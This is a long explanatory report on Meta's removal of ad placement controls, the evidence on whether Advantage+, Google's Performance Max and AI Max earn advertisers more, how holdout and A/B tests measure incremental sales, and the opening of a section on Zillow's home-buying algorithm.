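Buyers who can no longer exclude a placement can bid less for it using settings Meta calls value rules. These rules can raise a bid by up to 1,000% or lower it by up to 90% for particular ages, genders, locations, devices or placements.

Suppose the garden shop wants to stay out of Stories because the tall format crops its tables. It normally bids $8 per thousand views there, and the best rival bid in each auction is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, so the shop wins 80% of the time. A 90% cut lowers its bid to $0.80, so it wins 8% of the time. If it used to get 5,000 views a day in Stories, it now gets 500.

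The cut does even less where few others want the space. If the best rival bid varies between $0 and $2, the shop wins every auction at $8 and still wins 40% at $0.80. If no rival ever bids more than 50 cents, the cut doesn't reduce the shop's views at all. Placements that other advertisers consider poor are likely to have weak competition, and they are also the ones a buyer is most likely to want to avoid. (Meta's real auction also considers how likely the person is to respond, which changes these numbers but not the principle.)

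The order of the rules matters too, because only the first one that matches a person applies. Suppose the shop's first rule raises bids by 20% for women over 45 and its second cuts bids for Stories by 90%. A woman of 50 looking at Stories matches the first rule, so the shop bids 20% more for her. For the cut to apply to her, the shop would have to put the Stories rule first.

A 90% cut is nearly as good as a block for a shop whose only objection to Stories is poor value, and it still allows an occasional cheap sale. But it is no use to a company that must keep its ads away from certain content, because a single view in the wrong place may be the harm the company is trying to prevent.

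### Who is affected and what they can still block

Early reports that Meta was removing manual placement controls were uncertain. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on August 20, 2026, that Meta was notifying some advertisers but had given no date. The notice covered devices and operating systems as well as placements and platforms, according to Castella Media's *Meta Is Taking Away Your Ad Placement Controls*. EasyInsights' *Meta Is Removing Manual Placement Controls From Ad Sets* said the change mainly affected sales and leads campaigns. On August 25, the consultant Bram Van der Hallen wrote that some advertisers had lost the control, though he hadn't seen this himself. Meta's help pages still described manual selection as available.

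By October 12, Meta had removed the ad placement controls from campaigns aimed at engagement, leads, app promotion or sales, according to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026). Campaigns aimed at awareness or traffic still had the controls, though Hutchinson thought Meta would probably remove those soon too.

The garden shop is in the affected group because it wants sales. It could get its exclusions back, and with them control of where its ads appear, by choosing traffic as its objective. But the system would then target people who visit the website instead of people who buy.

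Advertisers can still set some firm blocks for a whole account. Meta has pointed those who need more control to account-level exclusions of placements and platforms, while warning that these may reduce results, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta updates placement recommendations to enhance Ad delivery*. Campaigns keep their Advantage+ status under these exclusions. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* explains that advertisers can also block categories of publisher on the Audience Network or upload their own list of apps and websites, and can filter the content that appears beside their ads. Meta says it can't guarantee that every publisher and piece of content will meet an advertiser's standards.

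An account-level block is good enough for a shop that never wants to appear in mobile games. It works badly for an agency that runs several clients through one account, because blocking a placement for one client blocks it for all of them. It also prevents the simplest test, in which a firm runs one campaign with a placement and one without it.

Meta's October guidance first describes a different kind of control, which lets advertisers supply separate pictures or videos for each placement. The garden shop could upload a tall photograph for Stories that shows the whole table. This would solve its cropping problem and remove its reason for leaving Stories, but it wouldn't help a firm that objects to the placement itself.

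### How close Meta is to full automation

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Meta thought Zuckerberg's goal of full automation was possible by the end of 2026.

Meta has come closest to taking full control from advertisers in placement, the choice of where ads appear. In most types of campaign, advertisers can now control placement only through account-wide blocks. Meta's system also divides the budget in an Advantage+ campaign and treats most audience choices as suggestions.

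Advertisers have been slower to hand over the creative work. Hayley Owen of Deutsch told Marketing Brew that she had offered clients creative work generated by Meta, but none had accepted. Jeremy Schulkin of the agency Hawke Media said his firm put 60% to 70% of its Meta spending through Advantage+, mostly to choose audiences and divide budgets.

Meta reported $59.36 billion in advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026 and said its Advantage+ suite was bringing in more than $75 billion a year. At that quarter's pace, Meta's advertising would bring in about $237 billion a year, so Advantage+ accounts for roughly a third of the total, depending on what Meta counts as part of the suite. The suite's annual rate was $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so it grew 25% in three quarters, somewhat faster than Meta's advertising as a whole, which grew 27% in a year.

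Two tools would address the objection that Meta's system lacks information about how a brand should look, but they are recent or unfinished. In June 2026, according to advertising.gr's *Meta*, the company announced a creative platform, due within months, that would learn from a business's past ads and let it define a "brand memory". Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* that in October Meta was still testing a way for firms to upload their strategy and brand voice guidelines. As of early November, a business could hand over most of the buying, but if it had particular ideas about how its ads should look, it still had to make or check the ads.

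Three Meta engineers wrote in October that one of the company's own AI agents had worked in demonstrations but made things up in regular use. They split it into 14 specialised agents directed by 1,300 lines of fixed rules, and let a language model reason in only one of seven steps, as Rijo reported. About two-thirds of the system's changes now go through without significant human editing. This system is separate from the ones that edit ads, so it is weak evidence of their error rate, but it does show that Meta relies on fixed rules and human correction when it bears the consequences of an agent's mistakes.

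### Pictures nobody approved

Several brands have discovered that Meta was showing ads they had never seen. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody there had made. An account update had opted the company in to a generative feature, and Bookshop.org has since turned off all of Meta's AI ad features. The clothing brand True Classic, which sells mainly to men aged 30 to 45, had a successful ad showing a young man in a fleece set. Meta replaced him with an AI-generated grandmother in an armchair, and the ad ran for several days before customers told True Classic, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider.

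Other faults changed how the product looked. In an ad for a patio company, Meta's AI stretched the photograph until grass seemed to grow over the patio. In June 2026, its automatic resizing distorted an image of a bicycle sold by the retailer REI so that the bicycle shown couldn't physically exist. Brie Read, chief executive of the clothing brand Snag Tights, said in *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (Marketing Brew, 2026) that an ad showing something that isn't real amounts to scamming the customer.

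A buyer could not have prevented these faults by reviewing the ads more carefully before launch. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects in work they had in front of them, but True Classic's staff approved one ad and Meta showed people another, so customers saw the grandmother before the staff did.

Human review has worked much better where Meta's tools only propose a change. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* describes two ads suggested to the consultant Jessica Gleim. One turned a client's pajama dress into a shirt and trousers, and the other featured men for a women-only networking group. She judged the tools unusable for her clients. These errors are about as bad as those in changes made automatically, but review works better here because Meta asks for approval first.

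Meta says advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time in their account settings, and that the tests use only a small share of views. Snag Tights wrote in February 2026 that it had opted out of every AI feature it could, yet some of its budget had still gone to testing AI-generated ads. The tests stopped after the brand asked Meta directly. Meghan Kelly of the agency Formada Social found that AI features came back on when her team copied an approved ad. Part of the problem may be that account-wide testing and the individual features in each ad have separate switches, so a person who finds one set believes they have turned everything off.

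Meta promised to save advertisers' opt-outs starting in March 2026. Most of these complaints are older, so the change may have fixed some of the problems, but it hasn't fixed all of them. The Bookshop.org case came to light in October, and around the same time the agency Exverus said Meta's AI had translated its copy and generated images in campaigns where nobody had enabled those features. A saved opt-out may not cover features introduced after the advertiser saved it.

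These accounts come from perhaps a dozen named companies, and journalists sought out unhappy ones. Nobody outside Meta knows how often the tools spoil an ad. The cases do show that unwanted changes can reach the public without the advertiser's knowledge, and that opting out hasn't always prevented them.

Meta's new terms, which take effect on October 30, 2026, hold the advertiser responsible for such edits. According to Adweek's reading, this includes edits made by features that Meta switches on by itself. The earlier wording that Adweek quoted applied only when the advertiser had chosen to use the tools. Rijo couldn't check the quotations against Meta's text, and notes that the earlier wording doesn't appear in the terms dated March 2024. Other parts of the contract already favoured Meta, including a cap on its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater. Advertisers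 accept the new terms by continuing to use the service, without having to sign them.

### Meta's case and the agencies' complaints

Meta defends automation mainly on average results. When it launched shopping campaigns in 2022, it cited 15 tests in which they cut the cost per purchase by 12% compared with advertisers' usual campaigns. It claimed that campaigns without targeting exclusions performed 22% better, and that ad sets with automated placements had an 11.7% lower cost per result. A spokesperson told Marketing Brew that changes to Andromeda in late 2025 raised ad quality on Facebook by 14%.

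Meta produced all these figures itself. It hasn't published the size or dates of the placement experiment, or how the advertisers in the manual group had set up their campaigns. Advertisers count as "manual" whether they carefully exclude one bad placement or carelessly select only two, and the careless ones may account for much of the gap.

Some advertisers can also pay more under automation even when the average advertiser saves. If automated placements cut costs by 16% for nine advertisers in ten and raise them by 27% for the tenth, the average saving is still 11.7%. A company that looks only at the average will see a reason to remove a control that hurts most of the advertisers who use it, even though it may be essential to the rest.

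The argument that automation makes advertising more accessible is more convincing. A small shop has neither a media buyer nor enough sales to learn from. Without Advantage+, its owner would realistically be guessing which audiences to target, so the shop gives up very little by letting Meta choose. The large brands that complain most about losing controls have staff who know how to use them.

Agencies don't reject the automation as a whole either. Daniel Johnson of We Scale Startups has seen gains from Meta's tools for tasks other than creative work, though he treats the platform's numbers only as a guide to direction. He objects to the creative tools, which consistently do worse in his tests than the outside systems he uses. Schulkin said the system tends to steer ads towards "low-quality placements", and that Hawke Media keeps seeing too much money go to those, and to regions and groups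 of people who don't respond. A budget cap can't catch this kind of overspending, because the total is what the client agreed to.

Meta and the agencies also disagree about whether opting out carries a penalty. Meta told Marketing Brew that it doesn't, and that using Advantage+ is not a weighted factor in how its algorithm delivers ads. But Owen said she feels pressure to accept some of the lower-risk suggestions so that her campaigns don't suffer.

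Both could be right, because a buyer who excludes half the places where an ad can run leaves the system fewer cheap opportunities, which will probably raise the cost per sale even if the exclusion doesn't affect Meta's ranking. From the outside, the buyer can't tell whether a higher cost comes from a penalty or from having fewer options. In the same statement, the spokesperson said that manual controls beyond certain limits may switch a campaign to "Advantage+ off" and reduce some of the benefits, and that the system may then prompt the advertiser to turn automation back on.

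Meta's defaults are harder to defend. *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* (Rijo, 2026) describes a feature that may open a product page inside Meta's app when someone taps an ad. Meta cites a test on 117,700 advertisers in which the feature produced 3% more conversions. Even if that figure is accurate, it is a reason to offer the feature, but Meta chose to switch it on in ads that were already running and left businesses that disagreed to find the setting. According to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, Meta responded to complaints about its creative tools by telling brands, in effect, that the problem is theirs.

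### When the seller decides what to buy

Meta sells advertising space, chooses which space each advertiser buys, and counts the resulting sales. A firm would normally be wary of a supplier that decided what the firm ordered. Meta has a strong reason to serve advertisers well, because those who make money return with bigger budgets. But its interests differ from theirs in two areas, and the automated settings cover both.

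The first control is over where ads run. Suppose a garden shop, a bank and a games company can bid on a slot in a mobile game, and the winner pays the next-highest bid. Meta's system predicts that a thousand views are worth $6 to the shop, $5 to the bank and $1 to the games company. If the shop and the bank both exclude mobile games, the games company has no competition and pays almost nothing. If neither does, the shop wins and pays $5.

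If the views are worth $6, the shop gains $1 and its exclusion was a mistake, as Meta's averages would suggest. If half the clicks are accidental and the views are worth only $3, the shop loses $2. Meta collects $5 in both cases. Whether the shop gains or loses depends on the accuracy of Meta's $6 prediction, which the shop can do little to check. An exclusion protected the shop against a bad prediction, but a 90% bid cut protects it only partly.

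The other difference concerns how much to spend. Suppose the shop makes $40 on each sale before advertising, and its $200 a day brings in ten sales, at an average cost of $20 each. If the first $150 brought in nine of those sales, the last $50 bought only one, at a loss of $10. The shop would make more by spending $150, but Meta earns more if it spends $200. The owner can't see the loss from the average cost of a sale, which is still well below $40. A cap on bids would help, but the strategy Meta recommends doesn't have one.

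To find that point, an advertiser needs to know how results change with spending. In July 2026, Meta removed a curve of expected daily outcomes from the estimates it gives to outside software and did not replace it. Farah and Jain explained that Meta had retired the service behind the curve, and there is no evidence of any other motive. Meta has also introduced an estimate of what a campaign will spend each day at its target cost, based on two days of results from similar campaigns. This estimate shows how much the shop could spend, but not whether it should spend that much.

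None of this proves that Meta steers money against its customers' interests. Rijo reports that Meta's advertising revenue grew 26% in the latest quarter, more from higher prices than from more ads. Prices would rise if Meta pushed advertisers into auctions they would rather avoid, but also if better predictions made each view worth more. PPC Land makes a similar point about the 11.7% saving, which Meta measured itself using an outcome it defined.

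Ad platforms can automate without removing exclusions. Microsoft's advertising business introduced lists of up to 10,000 blocked websites in August 2025, and in December Amazon added new categories of content that advertisers can avoid. These companies also profit from selling ads, so the conflict of interest alone can't explain Meta's choice. Meta may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that most exclusions cost advertisers money.

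An advertiser who disagrees has little bargaining power. The controls were product features, never contractual rights, and Meta reserves the power to change its advertising policies without notice. Snag Tights is exploring moving some of its spending to Reddit, TikTok, Substack and podcasts, but that would be much harder for a shop that gets 90% of its customers from Meta.

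## Whether automated campaigns earn more, and how an advertiser can tell

A shop might give up control of its advertising if automated campaigns earned it more. The sales figures in Ads Manager can't show whether they do, because they include sales that would have happened without the ads. To find out, an advertiser has to withhold its ads from some people and compare what they buy with what everyone else buys. In the largest published collection of such tests, manual campaigns had a modest lead over Advantage+, but the collection comes from a company that sells the tests and covers mostly big advertisers.

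### Credited sales and extra sales

Platforms use attribution rules to decide which sales to credit to an ad. Under one common rule, Meta credits an ad if the buyer clicked on it in the previous seven days or saw it in the previous day. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to buy a bench from the garden shop, sees its ad on Tuesday morning and orders the bench that afternoon. Meta credits the sale to the ad, although she had decided to buy the bench before she saw it.

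An incremental sale is one that would not have happened without the ad. A holdout test can estimate total incremental sales, although nobody can identify which individual sales were incremental. The advertiser withholds the ads from a randomly chosen group of people or regions and compares sales in that group with sales among everyone else.

Suppose a furniture chain divides the country's regions into three groups that normally have equal sales. For a month, it runs no ads in one group, an automated campaign in another and a manual campaign in the third.

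| | No ads | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ads | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Sales the platform credits to the ads | n/a | $42,000 | $40,000 |
| Total sales | $100,000 | $125,200 | $128,800 |
| Incremental sales | n/a | $25,200 | $28,800 |
| Incremental share of credited sales | n/a | 60% | 72% |
| ROAS | n/a | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Incremental ROAS | n/a | 2.52 | 2.88 |

The manual campaign brought in $3,600 more in sales, although the automated one did better in the platform's figures. If the chain keeps 38 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, the automated campaign lost about $400 and the manual one made about $900. Going by the credited sales, the chain would think each had made more than $5,000.

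An automated system can cause this reversal by doing what the advertiser asked. Suppose it can show an ad to one of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 30 people would buy without the ad and 33 would buy with it. In the second, 2 would buy without it and 8 would buy with it. The platform would credit the ad with 33 sales in the first group and 8 in the second, so a system that maximises credited sales picks the first. The ad then produces three extra sales instead of six. A human buyer might make the same choice, but is much worse at finding the 30 people who would buy anyway.

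Attribution can also credit a platform with too little. *The Meta Report* (2025) by Haus, a company that runs holdout tests for advertisers, found that Meta under-reported its incremental sales by 15% on average when it counted only clicks in the previous seven days. In a white paper based on 307 studies, Meta claims that advertisers who rely on ordinary attribution give other channels credit for 31% of Meta's incremental sales, according to PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact*. This could happen if someone sees an ad for a bench on Instagram, later searches for the shop on Google and clicks an ad there.

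### Haus's tests of Advantage+

Haus analysed 640 tests of Meta advertising that its customers had run since the start of 2024. AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)* explains that the customers mostly switched ads off in some regions and compared total sales. The average test ran for 18.6 days, and Haus counted sales for another 8.8 days afterwards. In the tests that compared Advantage+ directly with manual campaigns, 58% of brands got a higher incremental ROAS from the manual ones. Advantage+ had a 12% lower incremental ROAS on average, at 18% lower daily spend, while Meta's own figures showed it ahead by 2.4%.

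Nearly all of Advantage+'s 12% shortfall comes from sales made after the ads stopped. Advantage+ was 9% ahead halfway through the average test and level when the ads stopped. Counting sales from the days afterwards raised the return on manual campaigns by 32% but the return on Advantage+ by only 17%, which left Advantage+ 11% behind (1.17 / 1.32 = 0.89). (AdExchanger reports that Advantage+ drove 17% less lift in this period, but 17% is how much its own return rose.) An advertiser who stopped after nine days would have chosen Advantage+. A short test is especially risky for a shop selling tables that people take weeks to choose.

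The lower spending makes the result somewhat worse for Advantage+, because a campaign that spends less can usually limit itself to its best opportunities and should earn more per dollar. But when more than a dozen brands that had put over 75% of their budget into one type of campaign tried an even split, their incremental ROAS fell by 18% on average. Haus thinks this is because splitting the budget also splits the data the system learns from. If many of the brands in the direct comparisons relied mainly on manual campaigns, Advantage+ may have had too little data to perform as well as it could.

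Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, suggested to an industry audience that Meta's algorithm may be "too good" at finding people who are about to buy. Both types of campaign spent about 15% of their budget on people who had already shown an interest in the brand, and Advantage+ had slightly more of its effect on new customers, 70% against 65%. These figures don't fit the simplest version of the theory, that Advantage+ shows ads mainly to past customers, but it could still be finding new customers who had already decided to buy.

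Haus doesn't say how many of the 640 tests were direct comparisons, and it gives no margin of error for these results. If 50 brands took part, a 58% share means 29 did better with manual campaigns and 21 with Advantage+. Tossing 50 coins would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. With 200 brands, a 58% share would be 116 to 84, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time.

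Haus also has a commercial interest, because advertisers who distrust Meta's figures are more likely to buy its tests. But much of its report is favorable to Meta. Across whole accounts, Meta's ads raised a brand's main measure of success by 19% on average, and Meta accounted for 77 of the 100 largest effects Haus had measured. Haus also stresses that Advantage+ did better for 42% of brands.

The size of the advertisers is a bigger problem for anyone else who wants to use the result. They spend an average of $14 million a year on Meta, nearly 200 times as much as the garden shop. A company with that budget presumably has skilled media buyers and the shop has none, so Advantage+ could easily be the better choice for the shop even if Haus is right about its own customers.

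### Asking for incremental sales

If the problem is that Meta's system targets credited sales, one remedy is to target incremental sales instead. Meta's Incremental Attribution setting directs a campaign towards sales that the ad is more likely to have caused. When Haus first examined this setting in 2025, it beat the standard one in only 43% of tests.

A year later the result had reversed. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) divides the incremental return under the new setting by the return under the standard one, so a ratio above 1 favours the new setting. The average ratio was 0.80 (80% interval 0.58 to 1.10) in tests from July 2024 to June 2025 and 1.26 (80% interval 1.11 to 1.43) in the following year. The earlier interval includes 1, so those tests did not firmly establish that the new setting was worse. Widening the later interval to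 the more usual 95% gives roughly 1.04 to 1.53, which still favours the new setting.

Part of the improvement comes from the later tests including many more brands that sell only through their own websites. The ratio for those brands rose from 0.94 to 1.38, while the ratio for brands that also sell elsewhere, such as in shops or on Amazon, rose from 0.76 to 1.02. If Haus's overall figures are simple averages across all the tests, website-only brands made up about a quarter of the earlier tests and 70% of the later ones. With the earlier mix, the later overall ratio would then have been about 1.10. Among brands that tested the setting repeatedly, results improved for some and got worse for others.

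Haus compared two attribution settings and did not repeat its comparison of campaign types, so none of this shows that Advantage+ now beats manual campaigns. But if changing the goal raises incremental returns, some of the weakness in the 2025 result probably came from the goal advertisers had given the system, which they can correct without going back to choosing audiences by hand. Kory has also said that Advantage+ may have improved a lot since the tests, which don't reflect later updates to Andromeda.

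### Meta's figures

Meta claims that advertisers earn much more with its automated tools. Kaplan (2025), in *Over Half a Trillion Dollars, 3.4 Million U.S. Jobs*, writes that American advertisers earn $4.52 per dollar spent when they use Meta's new AI tools, compared with an average of $3.71 for all American advertisers. He credits the tools with this 22% improvement and says the figures come from a large randomised trial.

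Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, doesn't say what Meta randomised. The method comes from *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023). It randomly varies whether people see an ad, which is a good way to measure what the ad earned. But unless Meta also randomly chose which advertisers used the AI tools, the 22% could just reflect the kind of advertiser that adopts them.

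Suppose automated tools have no effect on returns. Skilled advertisers, who account for 47% of spending, earn $4.52 per dollar with or without the tools and choose to adopt them. Everyone else earns $3.00 and doesn't adopt them. Adopters then earn 22% more than the overall average of $3.71, so the tools appear to raise returns by 22%. The reality is surely less extreme, but Tadelis and colleagues found in a field experiment on Facebook and Instagram that advertisers vary in their ability to earn a return.

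In June 2026 Meta announced a newer average return of $4.13 per dollar of ad spend across more than a million campaigns, up 25% since 2022. PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026) notes that the study ran for only a week, from April 13 to 20. The average combines automated and manual campaigns, so it can't show which earned more, though the increase fits Meta's claim that better AI has made its advertising more productive.

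*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022), an experiment with hundreds of thousands of advertisers, gives stronger evidence for Meta's system. Offsite data records what people do outside Meta's apps, such as buying from an advertiser's website. The researchers withheld ads from randomly chosen people within live campaigns and estimated how results would change if Meta could no longer use this data to decide who saw an ad. The median cost of an incremental customer, meaning one who would not have bought without the ad, was $43.88 with the data. The median loss in effectiveness would raise that cost to $60.19. Meta's targeting therefore does more than find people who would have bought anyway. But a manual campaign can use the same data, so the experiment doesn't show that automated campaigns earn more than manual ones.

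The most extreme figures on each side are harder to trust. The measurement company Fospha found that brands using Advantage+ had a 41% higher blended ROAS than those managing campaigns manually, according to Campaign India's *Meta's AI-led advertising growth accelerates in 2026*. If those brands chose Advantage+, the comparison has the same weakness as Kaplan's. At the other extreme, PPC Land cites a single test in which Advantage+ produced only 17% of the conversions Meta had credited to it.

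### When two ads reach different people

Meta also lets advertisers run their own experiments. In a lift test, a randomly chosen control group can't see the campaign's ads. Meta selects ads for this group as usual, but if the campaign's ad wins, Meta shows the runner-up instead. An A/B test randomly divides people between two campaigns and has no such control group.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain that Meta's A/B tool counts only sales that Meta attributes to an ad, while a lift test counts all sales in both groups, so A/B results don't establish which campaign has the larger incremental effect. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, which makes the admission more credible. The 15 tests that Meta cited when it launched its automated Advantage+ shopping campaigns were A/B tests. If they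 also counted only attributed sales, the automated campaigns may just have been better at reaching people who would have bought anyway.

A/B tests can also mislead an advertiser who wants to know which of two ads is more persuasive. Meta's system targets each ad at the people most likely to respond to it, so the two ads reach different people even during the test. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* how this pattern, known as divergent delivery, can reverse the result.

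Suppose the garden shop tests an ad about design against one about durability. Of the keen gardeners who see an ad, 10% respond to design and 8% to durability. Among casual browsers, 2% respond to design and 1% to durability. The design ad is better for both groups. But the system shows it to an audience of 20% gardeners and 80% browsers, and does the opposite with the durability ad:

- Design: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%
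- Durability: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 1% = 6.6%

The shop concludes that customers care more about durability and puts that message on its posters and its website, where it does worse. Braun and Schwartz measure the imbalance with an odds ratio. In this example, it is the odds that someone who saw the design ad is a gardener, divided by the same odds for the durability ad:

ρ = (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.8 / 0.2) = 1/16

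A ratio of 1 would mean both ads reached the same mix of people. The shop can't calculate the ratio because Meta doesn't tell it who the gardeners are.

Braun and Schwartz observed the pattern when they tested 14 Facebook ads for the City of Detroit in 2018, mostly to recruit city employees. For every ad, they requested an audience of people aged 18 to 40 near the city. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, compared with 47.4% for a patrol officer. The imbalance was small, but sex was one of the few characteristics they could check. They also included a holdout group for each ad, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it measures what each ad achieved among the people Meta chose for it, and those people still differed between ads.

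Burtch and colleagues could check much more, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each person's behaviour. They counted a difference between groups as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 lift tests, 0.16% of comparisons exceeded that threshold, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

They defend this as intentional, because an advertiser who will run the winning campaign on Meta wants to know how it performs with the audience Meta would find for it. This is a good defence when the choice is between Advantage+ and a manual campaign, since finding the audience is part of what the advertiser is paying for. It doesn't apply to the shop with its posters, or justify a comparison that counts only attributed sales.

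Advertisers can reduce divergent delivery by giving both ads identical settings, including fixed placements. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in the 20 tests that met their strictest conditions, three from their main sample and 17 from a two-year search. They also ran their own test, which showed ads only in the Facebook news feed. Meta has now removed most placement controls, so an advertiser who wants sales could run that test only by blocking the other placements for its whole account.

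### Google's Performance Max and AI Max

Performance Max, which Google launched in 2021, runs a single campaign across Google's search results, shopping listings, YouTube and other advertising space. As with Advantage+, the advertiser supplies a goal and a budget, and the system decides where to spend it. Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) reports that marketers disliked it from the start because they could see little of what it did and had few ways to direct it. In 2024 Google added clearer reports on where ads ran on YouTube, along with filters for those placements. Google most likely did this because advertisers had complained, though it may also have wanted to persuade cautious ones to spend more.

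Advertisers can also exclude searches for their own brand. Brand searches are an obvious source of credited sales that aren't incremental, since a person who types the garden shop's name into Google is already looking for it. Google's results can't show whether the exclusion helps, because brand searches inflate them. Haus's customers tested the exclusion with three groups of regions, running Performance Max with brand searches in one, without them in another, and not at all in the third.

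The results varied widely. Excluding brand searches brought in more incremental revenue in half the tests, and 24% more on average across all tests. It also reduced the cost of winning a new customer by 19% to 60% in every test that measured it. But the cookware company Caraway got 1.95 times as much revenue when it included brand searches, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. A campaign can bring in more revenue from new customers even when each one costs more to win, if the advertiser also spends more. Google had overstated the performance of Caraway's campaign with brand searches by 33%.

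Brands with an average order above $238 also did better when they included brand searches. Haus suspects that these brands make too few sales for the system to learn from, and that excluding brand searches takes away some of the data it has. A shop that sells $3,000 tables might therefore do worse if it excluded brand searches. Advertisers could discover this only because Google let them turn brand searches on and off.

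AI Max brings similar automation to ordinary search campaigns, in which advertisers traditionally listed the searches they wanted their ads to appear beside. It looks for other relevant searches, adapts the ads' wording and can choose which page of the website to send people to. Google claims advertisers who turn it on typically get 14% more conversions or conversion value at a similar cost or return. That figure comes from Google's internal data and excludes retailers.

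Retailers seem to pay more for the extra sales from AI Max than for their existing ones. The software company Smarter Ecommerce studied more than 250 search campaigns with AI Max and found a 13% increase in conversion value, according to Search Engine Journal's *What SMEC's Data Reveals About AI Max Performance*. The company's podcast, Growing Ecommerce, gives 16% as the typical increase in cost per acquisition. Suppose both figures apply to a whole campaign that used to make 100 sales at an advertising cost of $50 each, and that the average order stays the same. The campaign now makes 113 sales at $58 each, which raises the total cost from $5,000 to $6,554, so each of the 13 extra sales costs about $120.

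PPC Land's *Independent tests show AI Max underperforms traditional match types* also reports, from the same analysis, that sales credited to AI Max had a ROAS about 35% lower than those from traditional keyword matching within the same campaigns. Ginny Marvin, responding for Google in Search Engine Land's *How to tell if Google’s AI Max for search is actually working*, says AI Max specialises in incremental sales, which often cost more than the ones an advertiser already gets.

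Marvin could be right. Traditional keywords might get credit for many people who would have bought anyway, while AI Max finds people who wouldn't have. If so, AI Max's low ROAS would be as misleading as Advantage+'s high one. But Smarter Ecommerce's figures are attributed sales, so they can't show whether her explanation is correct. Google's evidence includes results from the software company ClickUp, which got 20% more incremental conversions and a 16% higher incremental ROAS, according to Think with Google's *How brands use AI Max Search campaigns*. Google chose that example to promote the product.

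Google lets advertisers see which searches triggered their AI Max ads and which wording and pages people were shown. Advertisers can also run an experiment within a single campaign, with AI Max on for some of the traffic and off for the rest, as PPC Land's *Performance Planner gains one-click apply to live Google Ads campaigns* describes. *Make AI Max work for your business* (Ervin, 2026) announced in August 2026 that these experiments could now keep an advertiser's brand and location controls in place, so advertisers no longer have to give up those controls to find out what the automation is worth. But both parts of the experiment show ads, so it can't measure how many people would have bought without seeing any.

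Google also changes advertisers' settings for them. Since September 2026, it has been automatically upgrading campaigns that use certain older automated features to AI Max, according to Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns*.

### What a small shop can measure

Academic researchers don't seem to have published a randomised comparison of Advantage+ or Performance Max with manual campaigns. A shop that distrusts both Meta and Haus would have to run its own test. Google now offers a free library called GeoX for running regional experiments on any advertising platform, but a small shop makes too few sales for such a test to give a clear result.

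Suppose the garden shop splits its territory into halves that would each sell 150 items a month without ads. It advertises in one half and raises sales there by a fifth, to 180 items, which is about the average effect in Haus's tests. If sales vary only by chance, the difference of 30 has a standard error of √(180 + 150), or about 18. The 95% interval runs from −6 to 66, so after a month the shop can't rule out that the ads did nothing. With a lift of the same size, it could just rule that out after about six weeks.

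Comparing two types of campaign is far harder. If the manual campaign adds 30 sales a month and the automated one adds 12% fewer, the two halves sell 180 and 176.4 a month, a difference of 3.6 sales with a standard error of about 19. To distinguish that difference from chance, the shop would need roughly 19,000 sales in each half, which would take nearly nine years. Even that estimate is optimistic, because real regions also differ in things like weather and local competition.

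The shop can therefore find out whether its advertising works at all if it stops advertising in half its territory for six weeks. It can't tell whether Advantage+ is 12% worse than a manual campaign, and Meta will have changed the system many times before the shop could measure that difference.

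## Zillow's home-buying algorithm

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. Unlike an advertiser on Meta, it owned its pricing algorithm, employed people to correct it and eventually learned what each house sold for. It still lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses it bought in 2021. Former employees say that by then they could no longer correct offers that were too high.

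### From an estimate to an offer

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's value. A bad estimate might annoy a homeowner, but it cost Zillow very little, because the company made its money from advertising and referring customers to real estate agents.

By 2018 that business was growing more slowly. This led Zillow to launch Zillow Offers that April, according to Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), a lawsuit by investors who accuse the company of misleading them. Zillow Offers bought homes for cash, repaired them and resold them. Such companies are called iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". In 2019 Rich Barton, a co-founder returning as chief executive, set a target of 5,000 homes a month.

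Zillow planned to profit from fees and related services such as mortgages, not from reselling homes. It wanted its average result per home to stay within 2% of breaking even. With so little to gain on each home, it had to buy a great many. The Zestimate had been a way to attract visitors, but now the company's main plan for growth depended on pricing homes correctly.

At first, people helped set each offer. Zillow started from the Zestimate, a pricing expert adjusted it, and other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. An inspector then visited, and Zillow deducted the cost of repairs. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer in some markets. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarizes allegations that this change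 removed the pricing expert from the process. By June, about 900,000 homes qualified for such an offer.

### How a good estimate can lose money

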